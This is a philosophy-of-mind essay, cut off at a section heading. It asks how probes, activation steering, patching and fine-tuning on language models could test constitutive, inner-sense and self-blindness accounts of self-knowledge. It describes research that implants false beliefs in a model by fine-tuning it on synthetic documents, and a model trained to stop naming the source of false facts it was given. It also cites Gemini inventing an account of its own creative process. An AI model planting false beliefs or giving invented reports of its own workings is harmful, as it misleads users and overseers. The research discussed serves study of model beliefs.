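# How experiments on neural networks could test constitutive, inner-sense and self-blindness accounts of self-knowledge

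## Beliefs, self-reports and three ways to intervene on a network

In philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, desires, thoughts and beliefs. Most philosophers since Descartes have held that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world and of other minds, but they agree on little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) sets out eight competing kinds of account. These are hard to test on people, because nobody can give a person one new belief and leave the rest of the mind alone. Artificial neural networks are easier to experiment on. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that researchers have complete low-level access to a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can inspect its internal numbers, change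 them, and start again from the same state.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave the language model Llama 3.3 70B a false belief about cakes, or something that looks much like one. They had another model write documents (news articles, textbooks, academic papers) from a world in which cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then gave it tasks that depend on baking temperatures, without asking which temperature is right: writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained this way mostly relied on the implanted claim, unless it was as implausible as a new law of gravity.

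An experimenter can ask the cake model "Is 450°F the normal temperature for baking a cake?" and then "Do you believe that it is?" The training documents are about ovens and need not mention the model or its opinions. If the first answer has changed from no to yes, three theories of self-knowledge give different accounts of whether the second should change too, and how and why. On the constitutive view, a rational thinker's belief already includes the knowledge that it has the belief. On the inner-sense view, a separate mechanism has to detect the belief. If language models are self-blind, they can learn what they believe only from the sort of evidence an outsider could use.

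### Belief, self-ascription and self-report

The cake case involves three things that everyday talk does not distinguish. A *first-order belief* is a belief about the world, here that cakes bake at 450°F. A *self-ascription* is the internal judgement "I believe that cakes bake at 450°F", whether or not it is expressed in words. A *self-report* is the words a system produces about its own states, which may or may not express a self-ascription.

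Each can occur without the others, at least in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who accepts her therapist's opinion that she distrusts her mother when in fact she trusts her. Kate has the self-ascription without the attitude. Language models produce many self-reports that may not correspond to any actual state or process. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to mimicry of the many human accounts of writing in the training data. They count a report as introspective only if it is accurate and results from a causal process that links it to the state it describes. Accuracy alone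 is not enough, because mimicry can also produce accurate reports.

However, a sincere speaker can't answer the two cake questions independently. Answering yes to the first and no to the second amounts to saying, "Cakes bake at 450°F, but I don't believe that they do." G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences of this form in 1942. Both halves can be true together, since everyone fails to believe many truths, yet it is absurd to assert the whole. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) gives the standard explanation, which locates the absurdity in the act of asserting: people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence takes that back. There is nothing absurd about a pupil merely reading the first half off a worksheet and then adding that she doesn't believe it. So matching answers from a model might reflect a grasp of what assertion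 commits a speaker to. Philosophers still disagree about whether a language model asserts anything at all or is closer to the pupil with her worksheet.

### Transparency

A person can keep the two answers consistent without examining their own mind. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that to answer "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", a person must attend to the same outward facts as they would to answer "Will there be a third world war?" They judge whether there will be a war and report that judgement as their belief. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because the speaker looks through the belief to what it is about.

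Alex Byrne turned the observation into a rule of inference: from p, conclude "I believe that p". Matthew Boyle objects that this inference could not seem reasonable even to the person making it, since the fact that p does not in general imply that anyone believes it. Byrne's defence is that nobody reasons from a premise without believing it, so whoever follows the rule reaches a true conclusion even if the premise is false. Suppose the cake model follows the rule. It computes that cakes bake at 450°F and puts "I believe that" in front. The resulting self-report is true, even though the model is wrong about cakes. The rule works only in one's own case, because "it is snowing" is a poor guide to whether somebody else believes that it is snowing.

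A well-known objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Nishi Shah and David Velleman, is that considering whether p may create a belief where there was none. A person who had never thought about a third world war forms an opinion when asked, then truthfully reports it. The method cannot distinguish the new opinion from one the person already held. This matters for networks because they compute each answer afresh. A model that always answers "do you believe that p?" by working out whether p will seem to know its own beliefs perfectly, without having consulted any record of them.

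### Inside a language model

To find out which route a model takes, researchers have to look inside it. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a long stack of *layers*. Every layer does two jobs. A component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Both deliver their results by addition. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, a vector x leaves the layer as

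x′ = x + A(x) + F(x + A(x)),

where A is the contribution of attention and F that of the feed-forward network. The vector at any depth is thus the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and they call the numbers computed along the way *activations*.

After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total of the results gives the probabilities, which therefore depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Rome" exceeds the logit for "Paris" by 2, the network gives "Rome" about 7.4 times the probability of "Paris". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

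A *probe* is a second, much simpler model that a researcher trains to predict something from the network's activations alone, such as whether the sentence being processed is true. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on activations from layer 35 of the Llama model, using 200 true and false answers to quiz questions. A successful probe proves that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, as Zhang and colleagues warn. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than its intended target. Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier truth probes whose accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% once the test sentences included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also raises the possibility that truth probes track how coherent or likely a statement is.

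Probes only observe. *Activation steering* changes the computation while it runs. If h is an activation at some layer, v a vector of the same length and α a number that sets the strength, the network carries on from

h′ = h + αv.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats this additive form as the basic one. A common way to compute v, according to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to run two contrasting groups of examples through the network, average the activations within each group and subtract one average from the other. If one group contains true sentences and the other false ones, v may point roughly from "false" to "true". Adding v while the network processes a sentence about cakes is then an attempt to make the network treat that sentence as true. The intervention doesn't change the parameters, which are the stored numbers set by training, and it ends when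 v is no longer added.

In *ablation*, the researcher overwrites a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and looks for what the network can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they generally recommend a more targeted relative of ablation called *activation patching*. To find where a network handles the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, they would first run it on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They would then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones, and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". If the logits shift towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Zeroing the component could also disrupt the network's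 processing of English, or its representation of the sentence as being about a place, and the researcher would not know which loss had changed the answer.

Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations that are replaced, and the two tests often give different results. Some networks also contain backup components that partly compensate when the usual ones fail, so an ablation with little effect does not show that the component had no role.

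*Fine-tuning* trains a network further on new material, which changes its parameters. The cake model was made this way. The effect lasts and can influence every later conversation, but the researcher controls only the training material, not the internal changes it produces. Slocum and colleagues had to mark their invented documents with a tag and mix in the web pages, because otherwise the model mentioned the implanted fact too often when answering unrelated questions.

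### When a network counts as believing something

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some sceptics' argument that a language model cannot have beliefs because all it does is predict the next token. They say this confuses what training rewards with how the system succeeds. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet people track the truth about some things. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for an internal representation to count as belief-like. The representation should be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed. It should be coherent, staying the same when a sentence is reworded and reversing when the sentence is negated. It should work uniformly across subjects, and the network should use it in producing its output.

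Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, study only behaviour. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, players in a game of hidden roles, and pairs of conditions in social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers to a case depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful description of strong models, at least for yes-or-no matters, but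 it doesn't show what inside the network corresponds to the number.

A model's behaviour and its internal readings can conflict. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe nonetheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of that information reached the output, where the gap between the logits for YES and NO was usually wider for valid conclusions, with a score of 0.89. But the gap favoured YES in every case, so the answer never changed. Shifting the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The model's answers suggest it believed that the invalid conclusions followed, while its activations suggest it didn't, although the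 information in them didn't change its answers until the cut-off was moved.

Implanted beliefs can also produce conflicts. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Different probes gave conflicting results too. Ordinary truth probes classed most implanted falsehoods as true. In a smaller model, probes trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths detected most of the falsehoods, except the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues do not call this disbelief, because such a probe may have picked up a quirk of the synthetic documents.

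Behaviour can also mislead when a model follows a claim without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found this in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, where they placed false facts in a model's instructions. When an unmodified model went along with one, it almost always named the instructions as its source. They then trained a version to stop citing the source, but they concede that this made its behaviour harder to trust as evidence, because they had rewarded what they were measuring.

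From here on, this report therefore judges whether a network believes something mainly by how the network uses it. A network believes that p to the extent that it answers questions about p consistently, even when the questions are reworded or negated or the network is given counterarguments, and relies on p in inferences and choices when nothing in the prompt supplies p. Finding a readable internal representation of p strengthens the case, especially if altering it changes those answers and choices, but a probe reading alone is not enough. This standard does not address whether the network is conscious.

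Self-reports do not count towards meeting the standard for belief. If "I believe that p" were part of the evidence for the belief, the belief and its self-report could hardly occur separately, and no experiment could test whether they do. Excluding self-reports does not prejudge the constitutive view, since every network that meets the standard may still turn out to ascribe the belief to itself. The rule does exclude one of Slocum and colleagues' tests, in which they told the model to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", because a model might need self-knowledge to obey. Where consistency and use conflict, as they do over inverse-cube gravity, the network has no settled belief against which to check a self-report.

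## The constitutive view that believing includes knowing that one believes

Suppose the cake model meets this standard and so believes that cakes bake at 450°F. According to the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, if the model is rational and has the concept of belief, nothing more has to happen for it to believe that it believes this. He developed the view in a 1988 essay, in three 1994 lectures on whether people have an "inner sense", and in a 2009 paper. A 1996 book reprints the essay and the lectures.

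Shoemaker (1996), in *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture II*, rejects two simpler views. On the view he calls Cartesian, the mind is transparent to itself, so people are aware of every mental state they have and cannot be wrong about their own minds. On the other view, mental facts are as independent of introspective knowledge as physical facts are of perception. A thinker could have a belief and no means of noticing it, just as a mountain can exist in a world without eyes.

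Most critics of Descartes agree that people know their own minds in a special way. But as Shoemaker points out in *On knowing one's own mind* (1996), they deny both that this access is infallible and that having it is part of what it is to have a mind or a mental state. Shoemaker defended a limited version of the second of these claims.

### One state in two roles

Shoemaker was a functionalist, meaning he took a mental state to be whatever internal state has the right causes and effects, just as a clock is anything that keeps time. A physical state *realizes* a mental state if it plays that state's causal role, and Shoemaker distinguished a narrow and a broad sense of "realize". *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) illustrates the two senses with a brain state that represents red because red things normally cause it. The brain state itself is the *core realization*.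 The *total realization* also includes whatever allows the core to play its role, such as its connections to the eyes.

Shoemaker's 1994 lectures offer two ways in which a belief and its self-ascription might be connected. The belief and the self-ascription might have different cores but total realizations that "overlap in a certain way". Or they might share a core, with the belief's total realization "a proper part" of the self-ascription's. Shoemaker found the second option plausible for beliefs. Parrott (2017) quotes both options in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*.

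In the cake model, the core would be an internal state S that makes 450°F available whenever a baking temperature matters. S realizes the first-order belief together with the machinery that lets S guide answers and choices. If the model also has rationality, intelligence and the concept of belief, the same S realizes the self-ascription too. Arrows in the diagram stand for causes.

```
evidence that p ---> S ---> inferences and choices that rely on p
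                     |
                     +----> "yes" to "p?"
                     |
                     +----> "yes" to "do you believe that p?"
                                 ^
                                 |
               rationality, intelligence, concept of belief

belief that p              =  S + what S needs to guide answers and choices
belief that one believes p =  all of that + rationality, intelligence,
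                              concept of belief
```

On the constitutive view, a belief does not cause its self-ascription, because the two are not separate states. An inner-sense theorist would treat them as separate states, with the belief causing the self-ascription, so a fault could break that causal link without changing the belief.

The 2009 paper is about standing beliefs, which people keep while they are thinking of something else. According to the summary in *Rationalism* (2015), an MIT seminar handout, having a belief involves a tendency to reason from it and act on it when it becomes relevant. The belief, together with rationality and conceptual competence, makes up the belief that one has it. The self-ascription is therefore the larger state and contains the first-order belief, so it cannot continue after that belief is gone.

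Shoemaker limited the claim to *available* beliefs, those that a person is poised to assent to, use as premises and be guided by. He allowed that people can wrongly think they lack a belief, but not that they can wrongly think they have one. He thought that apparent cases of the second mistake involve contradictory beliefs. For example, suppose Kate accepts her therapist's opinion that she distrusts her mother. If distrust here means believing that her mother is unreliable, Shoemaker would have to say that Kate does believe this, but believes the opposite more strongly and is wrong only about which belief dominates. This description is strained, because Kate may simply have deferred to an expert.

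The clause about rationality, intelligence and mental concepts, called the *rationality proviso*, protects the thesis from some easy counterexamples. An animal, for instance, may have sensations but no beliefs about them. *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* (Winokur 2022) quotes Annalisa Coliva's example of a speaker who judges that p, gives evidence for p and withdraws the judgment if required, but cannot answer "Do you believe that p?" Coliva thinks the speaker lacks the concept of belief, so the thesis doesn't apply to that speaker.

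However, a proviso can also make a claim necessarily true just through the meaning of its words. The guide to the lectures gives the example of humans who are short-lived by our standards. Necessarily, they all die before the age of 120, but this follows from the meaning of "short-lived", not from human nature. Shoemaker has to show that the necessity in his thesis comes from the nature of belief, and not merely from the words "rational" and "has the concept of belief".

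### The argument about George

Shoemaker argued for the thesis indirectly. If beliefs were independent of our knowledge of them, he reasoned, there could be a thinker with normal rationality, intelligence and concepts who could learn about his own beliefs only in the way other people could, by watching his behaviour or studying his brain. Shoemaker called this condition self-blindness, by analogy with ordinary blindness, which removes one source of knowledge but leaves the intellect intact. Occasionally failing to notice a belief does not count as self-blindness, since everyone does that.

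Shoemaker asks us to imagine a self-blind man named George. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, also written for the MIT seminar, break the argument into six steps, which come to this:

1. George has the concept of belief, so he can see that there is something wrong with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."
2. Because he is rational, he avoids saying such things.
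3. He also sees that he should give the same answer to "Is it raining?" and "Do you believe that it is raining?"
4. If we continue in this way, we find nothing in George's words or actions that would reveal his condition.
5. But then everybody might be in George's position, and we would have no way to tell.
6. It is better to conclude that there is no such condition.

The fourth step has to cover more than two habits of speech. George must also use "I believe" to hedge, as someone who has lost her keys might say "I believe they're in my office" on a hunch. And he must volunteer information about himself when it is useful. Shoemaker argued that he would do this too. George takes p as a premise and acts on it, and he knows that people who act on the assumption that p behave just like people who believe that p. So when a partner in a joint task needs to predict what he will do, he will see the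 point of saying "I believe that p."

Shoemaker considered whether George might reveal his self-blindness if his evidence about the weather suggested that it was raining and his evidence about himself suggested that he did not believe it. In Byrne and Paul's version of the case, the cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but the man is going out without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would spoil. If he saw a neighbour do that, he would conclude that the neighbour did not believe it was raining. So his evidence seems to support "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which he knows he must not say, and his puzzlement would distinguish him from a normal person.

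Shoemaker replied that the case is contradictory. George's full third-person evidence about what he believes should include that he has excellent evidence of rain, and people with excellent evidence of rain generally believe that it is raining. Byrne and Paul think this reply assumes what it is meant to establish. The wet cat is part of George's evidence only if he believes that the cat came in wet. To count his evidence about the weather as evidence about himself, he must already know what he believes about the cat, and we can't assume that a self-blind man knows that. I think they are right about the reply, but their objection affects only this one argument for the fourth step.

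Amy Kind raises a different objection in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003). She argues that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. George lacks introspective awareness, but he can use third-person evidence, and Kind thinks this evidence can explain how he handles Moore's sentences. So he can know many of his beliefs and still be self-blind.

But such evidence is not always available. Smithies, in *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, points out that people can know what they believe even when the belief has no relevant effect on their behaviour. For example, if someone asks George whether he believes that Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia, and the subject has never come up before, he has no past behaviour to consult.

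George does have the transparency method used in the third step, which is to consider whether Ulan Bator is the capital and answer accordingly. This method works only in one's own case, so it isn't third-person evidence. If George learns what he believes this way, he is not self-blind by Shoemaker's definition. But this doesn't establish the constitutive view. Alex Byrne treats the method as an inference, and if he is right, the self-ascription is a separate state with its own cause.

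Charles Siewert questions the part of the argument about cooperation. According to Winokur, Siewert supposes that there could be social animals that cooperate well because their actions reveal their attitudes, even though they do not represent their own minds. These animals could not justify their actions to one another, because a justification has to mention relevant facts about the agent's own beliefs and desires. If Siewert is right, the ability to explain oneself is better evidence of self-knowledge than smooth cooperation, which is weak evidence.

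### From George's behaviour to the impossibility of self-blindness

If the first four steps succeed, George behaves exactly like a man with ordinary self-knowledge. Byrne and Paul ask why we should agree that he has it, since Shoemaker may only have described a good strategy for faking it. Shoemaker himself was only "tempted to say", as quoted in the MIT handout, that a creature knows its beliefs and desires if everything is as if it does. One objection in the handout is that people sometimes confabulate, or sincerely invent accounts of their own minds, and that listeners habitually defer to what others say about themselves. Convincing self-reports are therefore easier to produce than self-knowledge.

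Parrott defends Shoemaker against the charge of behaviourism, the doctrine that having a mental state is just a matter of behaving in certain ways. On his reading, the argument is about George's reasoning: George's rationality is enough for him to work out which actions are appropriate given what he takes to be true, and in many situations those actions include ascribing beliefs to himself. This is a better argument than one from outward behaviour alone, but it depends on stipulating that George is rational and understands what he is saying. We can't stipulate that about a language model, which might have learned to talk as George does from human conversation.

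Byrne and Paul add that even if George has self-knowledge, it doesn't follow that the rest of us lack an inner sense. His laborious reasoning might be a backup for it. People with red-green colour blindness rely on other cues to use the words "red" and "green". They do this so well that most of them don't find out about their condition until they take a special test, and nobody had discovered it before 1798. Their success doesn't show that other people lack normal colour vision.

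The fifth step could also support a different conclusion. If George manages as well as everybody else on third-person evidence, perhaps everybody else relies on it too. Alison Gopnik, Peter Carruthers and Quassim Cassam are among those who deny that people have a specially secure and private way of knowing their own beliefs. Georges Rey resisted this conclusion in 2013 with what he called a modest introspectionism, on which people have direct access to some of their attitudes. He treated this access as a fact about how human minds work, so other minds could work differently.

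### Whether rationality requires self-knowledge

Another of Shoemaker's arguments does not depend on George's ability to pass for normal. Rational thinkers revise their beliefs to remove inconsistencies when new evidence comes in. Shoemaker argued that they need to know what they believe to do this, because which arguments deserve attention depends on what they already believe. One objection is that the revision could happen automatically, without the thinker representing her beliefs as beliefs. A reply on Shoemaker's behalf, given in the MIT handout, is that some of the things people do to resolve an inconsistency, such as running a further experiment, make sense only if they have beliefs about their beliefs.

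That seems too strong. A baker whose cakes burn at 450°F may reason that either the thermometer is faulty or the recipe is wrong, and so check the oven. She can do this by thinking about the thermometer and the recipe, without thinking that two of her beliefs conflict. She would need that further thought to ask whether she had been gullible, or which of her other opinions came from the same bad cookbook.

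Moore's paradox gives a more direct argument from rationality to self-knowledge. The usual explanation of the paradox concerns assertion. If that explanation is complete, George's caution shows only that he understands what asserting something commits him to. But silently believing "it is raining and I don't believe that it is" also seems irrational. *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality* (Gertler 2021) describes how Declan Smithies builds on this. Smithies assumes that such beliefs are always irrational and argues that the best explanation is that rational thinkers know all their beliefs.

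Barnett disagrees in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*. He argues that Moore's paradox supports none of several possible rational requirements on someone who believes that p. The strongest is that she know that she believes it. A weaker one is that she believe that she does, and a weaker one still is that she not believe that she doesn't. His point is easiest to see for the two stronger requirements. Someone who believes that it is raining but has no opinion about whether she believes it doesn't have the paradoxical belief, even though she lacks self-knowledge.

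Barnett finds some familiar objections to these demands less convincing. One is that they generate a regress, since a thinker who must know that she believes that p must also know that she believes *that*, and so on. He answers that the demand to believe whatever follows from one's beliefs has the same problem, yet few people conclude from this that rationality has nothing to do with logic. Another objection appeals to misleading evidence. Suppose a man believes that his mother loves him, but many psychologists tell him that he doesn't believe it. Perhaps he should suspend judgement about whether he does. He would then lack the self-ascription because he had responded sensibly to the evidence, not because of any fault in his rationality or his concepts.

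### Parrott's alternative explanation

Parrott accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that self-blindness is impossible. He denies that the constitutive view follows. The argument from George has a simple form:

- If beliefs and self-ascriptions are wholly distinct states, self-blindness is possible.
- Self-blindness is not possible.
- Therefore beliefs and self-ascriptions are not wholly distinct.

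Parrott rejects the first premise. Two properties can be independent even though things of a certain kind can't have one without the other. For example, weighing a ton is independent of being a mammal, since a small truck can weigh a ton, but no elephant can weigh a ton without being a mammal. That follows from the nature of elephants. Similarly, rational thinkers may be unable to have beliefs without first-person access to them because of what it is to be rational, rather than what it is to believe something.

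To explain why rationality requires such access, Parrott describes a man who notices that he keeps checking his locks and glancing over his shoulder. This behaviour is good evidence that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe, but not that it *is* unsafe. A rational thinker who ascribes a belief to himself takes there to be adequate reasons for it, and if he judges that there are none, he should drop the belief at once. But a belief he ascribes to himself from behavioural evidence may differ from his judgement. Parrott says he can rely on such evidence now and then, but if he always did, his beliefs would be too remote from his sense of the reasons for them.

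Parrott also uses the neighbourhood example to argue that a belief can outlast the judgement that normally goes with it. Suppose the area really was dangerous but became safe over the years. The man now says it is safe when asked, but he still looks over his shoulder and installs extra locks. Parrott thinks the old belief has survived and has merely stopped being rational. The example is weaker against Shoemaker because he restricts his thesis to available beliefs. A man who answers "no" when asked whether the area is unsafe is not poised to assent to the belief that it is, so Shoemaker's 2009 thesis doesn't imply that the man will ascribe that belief to himself.

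Shoemaker and Parrott disagree less about what rational thinkers are like than about why they are like that. Parrott concludes that rational thinkers are necessarily disposed to form true beliefs about their own attitudes. The MIT handout suggests that an inner-sense theorist could say something similar, by holding that if self-knowledge broke down completely, rationality would too. So finding that self-ascription and rationality always fail together would not favor Shoemaker's view over Parrott's.

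### The reverse thesis

Some philosophers defend a dependence in the other direction, from the self-ascription to the belief. Baumann (2017), in *If You Believe You Believe, You Believe*, argues that nobody can falsely believe that they believe p, although someone can believe p without believing that they do. According to Parrott, Coliva accepts the necessary connection in both directions. On such views, sincerely judging "I believe that p" can help make it true that one believes p, somewhat as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

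Crispin Wright's version concerns how we treat people's declarations about their own minds. Parrott describes it as deflationary and notes that it needn't deny that beliefs and self-ascriptions are distinct states. Finding separate mechanisms for the two in a brain or a network would therefore be unlikely to refute it. Stronger versions are easier to refute, because they imply that if a model came to judge sincerely that it believed cakes bake at 450°F, it would also believe that cakes bake at 450°F, and so would tend to set its ovens to that temperature. Training a model merely to say that it has this belief would not test the implication, because the words might not express any self-ascription.

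### What an experiment could break

Shoemaker's account of how one state plays two roles has a consequence for interventions. If a belief, together with the thinker's rationality, intelligence and concept of belief, makes up the self-ascription, then an intervention can remove the self-ascription only by damaging at least one of them. Shoemaker defended his thesis by philosophical argument, and whether any experiment can bear on it is a separate question.

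The contrary result would occur if disabling some component of the cake model stopped it from judging that it believes anything about baking temperatures, while it still wrote oven code for 450°F and still answered that cakes bake at that temperature. The model would also reason as well as before on other subjects and still be able to work out what other people believe, including their false beliefs. Its own belief would still be available in Shoemaker's sense, so even this single loss would contradict his 2009 thesis. Self-blindness would require the loss to extend to all the model's beliefs, and that would count against Parrott as well.

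Two precautions follow from the arguments above. The researcher must not have given the model misleading evidence about itself, as the psychologists did in the earlier example, because a rational thinker might respond by withdrawing a self-ascription. The tests of rationality and of the concept of belief must also exclude self-ascriptions. If failing to say "I believe that p" counted as irrational by definition, no result could count as a selective loss, and the thesis would be safe only because of how the researcher scored the test.

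## The inner-sense view that a separate mechanism detects beliefs

A cake model would contradict Shoemaker's thesis if it still wrote code that set ovens to 450°F but could no longer judge that it had any belief about baking temperatures. The inner-sense view would treat this as merely a fault, like a broken fuel gauge in a car that runs well. On this view, the belief and the self-ascription are distinct states, and a causal process that usually works leads from the first to the second.

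John Locke wrote in 1689 that the mind's source of ideas about itself "might properly enough be call'd internal Sense". The philosopher David Armstrong gave the idea its modern form in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described introspection as a "self-scanning process" and a "mere flow of information or beliefs". On this view, a reliable scanner can give people knowledge even if they know nothing about it. Philosophers who think that knowledge requires reasons the thinker has access to will not accept this. Armstrong also accepted that it is only a contingent fact that each scanner monitors its owner's mind. In principle, a scanner linked to somebody else's mind would reveal that person's beliefs just as directly.

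William Lycan is another well-known defender of inner sense. In *Inner Sense and the Broad Perceptual Model*, Kimble associates him and Ned Block with "monitoring consciousness", which is awareness of being in a mental state. This awareness might come from scanning the state or from forming a judgement about it. It differs from merely having the state available for reasoning and action.

### A mechanism that copies beliefs

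Armstrong's scanner is little more than a metaphor without an account of what it does. The philosophers Nichols and Stich propose a simple one in *Reading One's Own Mind*. They picture the mind as a set of boxes, and a representation is in the "Belief Box" if it plays the causal role of a belief, wherever in the brain it may be. A *monitoring mechanism* copies the representation p from the Belief Box, inserts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the Belief Box, since a self-ascription is also a belief. Similar copying produces "I want" and "I intend".

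A separate mechanism for detecting beliefs would explain why adults ascribe beliefs to themselves easily and mostly accurately, with no clear idea of how they do it. It would also explain how people can report thoughts that have no effect on their behaviour. In one study that Nichols and Stich cite, people had to say whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They reported silently running through a stretch of the alphabet, which an onlooker could not have seen, and their response times correlated with the number of letters they recalled.

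Nichols and Stich argue that transparency can't explain how people report their hopes or current thoughts. A person can answer "Do you believe that the team won?" by considering whether the team won, but doing so doesn't answer "Do you hope that the team won?" or "What are you thinking about?" This is a good argument for some kind of monitor, but it is weakest for belief, where transparency works best. A thinker might monitor its hopes and still use transparency for its beliefs.

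The mechanism is also simple only if beliefs are separate items that it can copy. Nichols and Stich point out that a program could easily copy representations in a computer's memory. A language model is a computer program, but its beliefs need not be stored as separate items. Fine-tuning changed the cake model's parameters, and there may be no single item among them that means "cakes bake at 450°F".

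### Two models of inner perception

Shoemaker distinguished two ways in which self-knowledge might resemble perception. One, the *object-perception model*, is based mainly on vision. Someone who sees a cup learns facts about it by being aware of the cup itself. They can see its shape and colour, distinguish it from other cups, and shift their attention from the cup to the saucer.

Beliefs do not fit this model well. Shoemaker assumed that what a belief is about depends partly on its relations to things outside the believer, so inspecting its intrinsic features, as one inspects the shape of a cup, would not reveal its content. He also argued that if people identified their beliefs by inspecting them, they should sometimes mistake one belief for another, which does not seem to happen. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* questions this last point, since people sometimes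 discover that they really believed a closely related claim all along. A copying mechanism avoids both problems because it reproduces the content without recognising it.

The *broad perceptual model* drops the comparison with seeing objects. Kimble takes two conditions to define it:

- **Causation:** the mental state causes the belief that one is in it, through some reliable mechanism.
- **Independence:** the mental state can exist without the person being aware of it.

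An inner-sense theorist can therefore agree that there is no organ of introspection and that beliefs do not produce sensations. Shoemaker's arguments about cups and attention do not affect the broad model, which makes it the serious rival to his own view. Applied to belief, it looks like this:

```
evidence that p ---> belief that p ---> inferences and choices that rely on p
                          |
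                          v
                       detector
                          |
                          v
              self-ascription "I believe that p" ---> self-report
```

On the inner-sense view, the belief itself must cause the detector to respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an alternative by Jordi Fernández, the "bypass model", in which the same evidence produces both the belief and the self-ascription. Seeing snow leads a person to believe that it is snowing, and also to believe that she believes it. The two beliefs would normally match, although neither causes the other. To distinguish the bypass model from an inner sense, a researcher would have to change the belief without changing the evidence. The self-ascription should then change if it comes from an inner sense, but stay the same if the bypass model is correct.

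Shoemaker replies to the broad model by arguing that self-blindness is impossible. Kimble answers that this argument overlooks monitoring, at least for perception. To judge the colour of a wall in red light, a person has to be sensitive to how the wall looks and to the lighting, but she doesn't have to judge that she is having a certain experience. This answer is harder to apply to belief, because Shoemaker's George ascribes his beliefs to himself as well as using them.

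According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brie Gertler suggests that an inner-sense theorist could also reply by refusing to call any self-blind creature rational. Shoemaker's claim would then be true by definition, even though the detector could still break.

### How a detector could fail

On the inner-sense view, the mechanism that detects beliefs is independent of them, so it can fail in several ways, but it need not ever fail. A model whose self-ascriptions always matched its beliefs would therefore not refute the view.

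The detector could miss a belief, in which case the cake model would rely on the 450°F figure without judging that it believed it. Shoemaker can accept this unless the belief is available and the model satisfies his rationality proviso.

The mechanism could also give a false alarm, leading the model to judge that it believed something it did not. In Nichols and Stich's scheme, this would happen if the mechanism copied something the thinker was only imagining and put "I believe that" in front of it. False alarms are harder for Shoemaker to accept, since he would have to find a contradictory belief behind each one.

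A detector might work for some forms of belief and not others. Nichols and Stich doubt that their copier could handle perceptual experiences, and tentatively add separate mechanisms for those. In a language model, a claim learned in training and a claim read in the prompt may take different internal forms, and a detector may respond to only one of them. The model might then act on both claims but ascribe only one belief to itself. On the constitutive view, the internal form shouldn't matter as long as both beliefs are equally available.

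On the inner-sense view, damage could destroy the detector and leave everything else intact. The thinker might still be able to report its beliefs. Nichols and Stich allow that people can also work out what they believe from what they know about minds in general, as they do with other people's beliefs. A model without its detector could do the same, or it could use transparency. So a researcher who disables a suspected detector should check whether the kinds of mistakes the model makes change, as well as whether it stops reporting its beliefs.

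### Evidence from people

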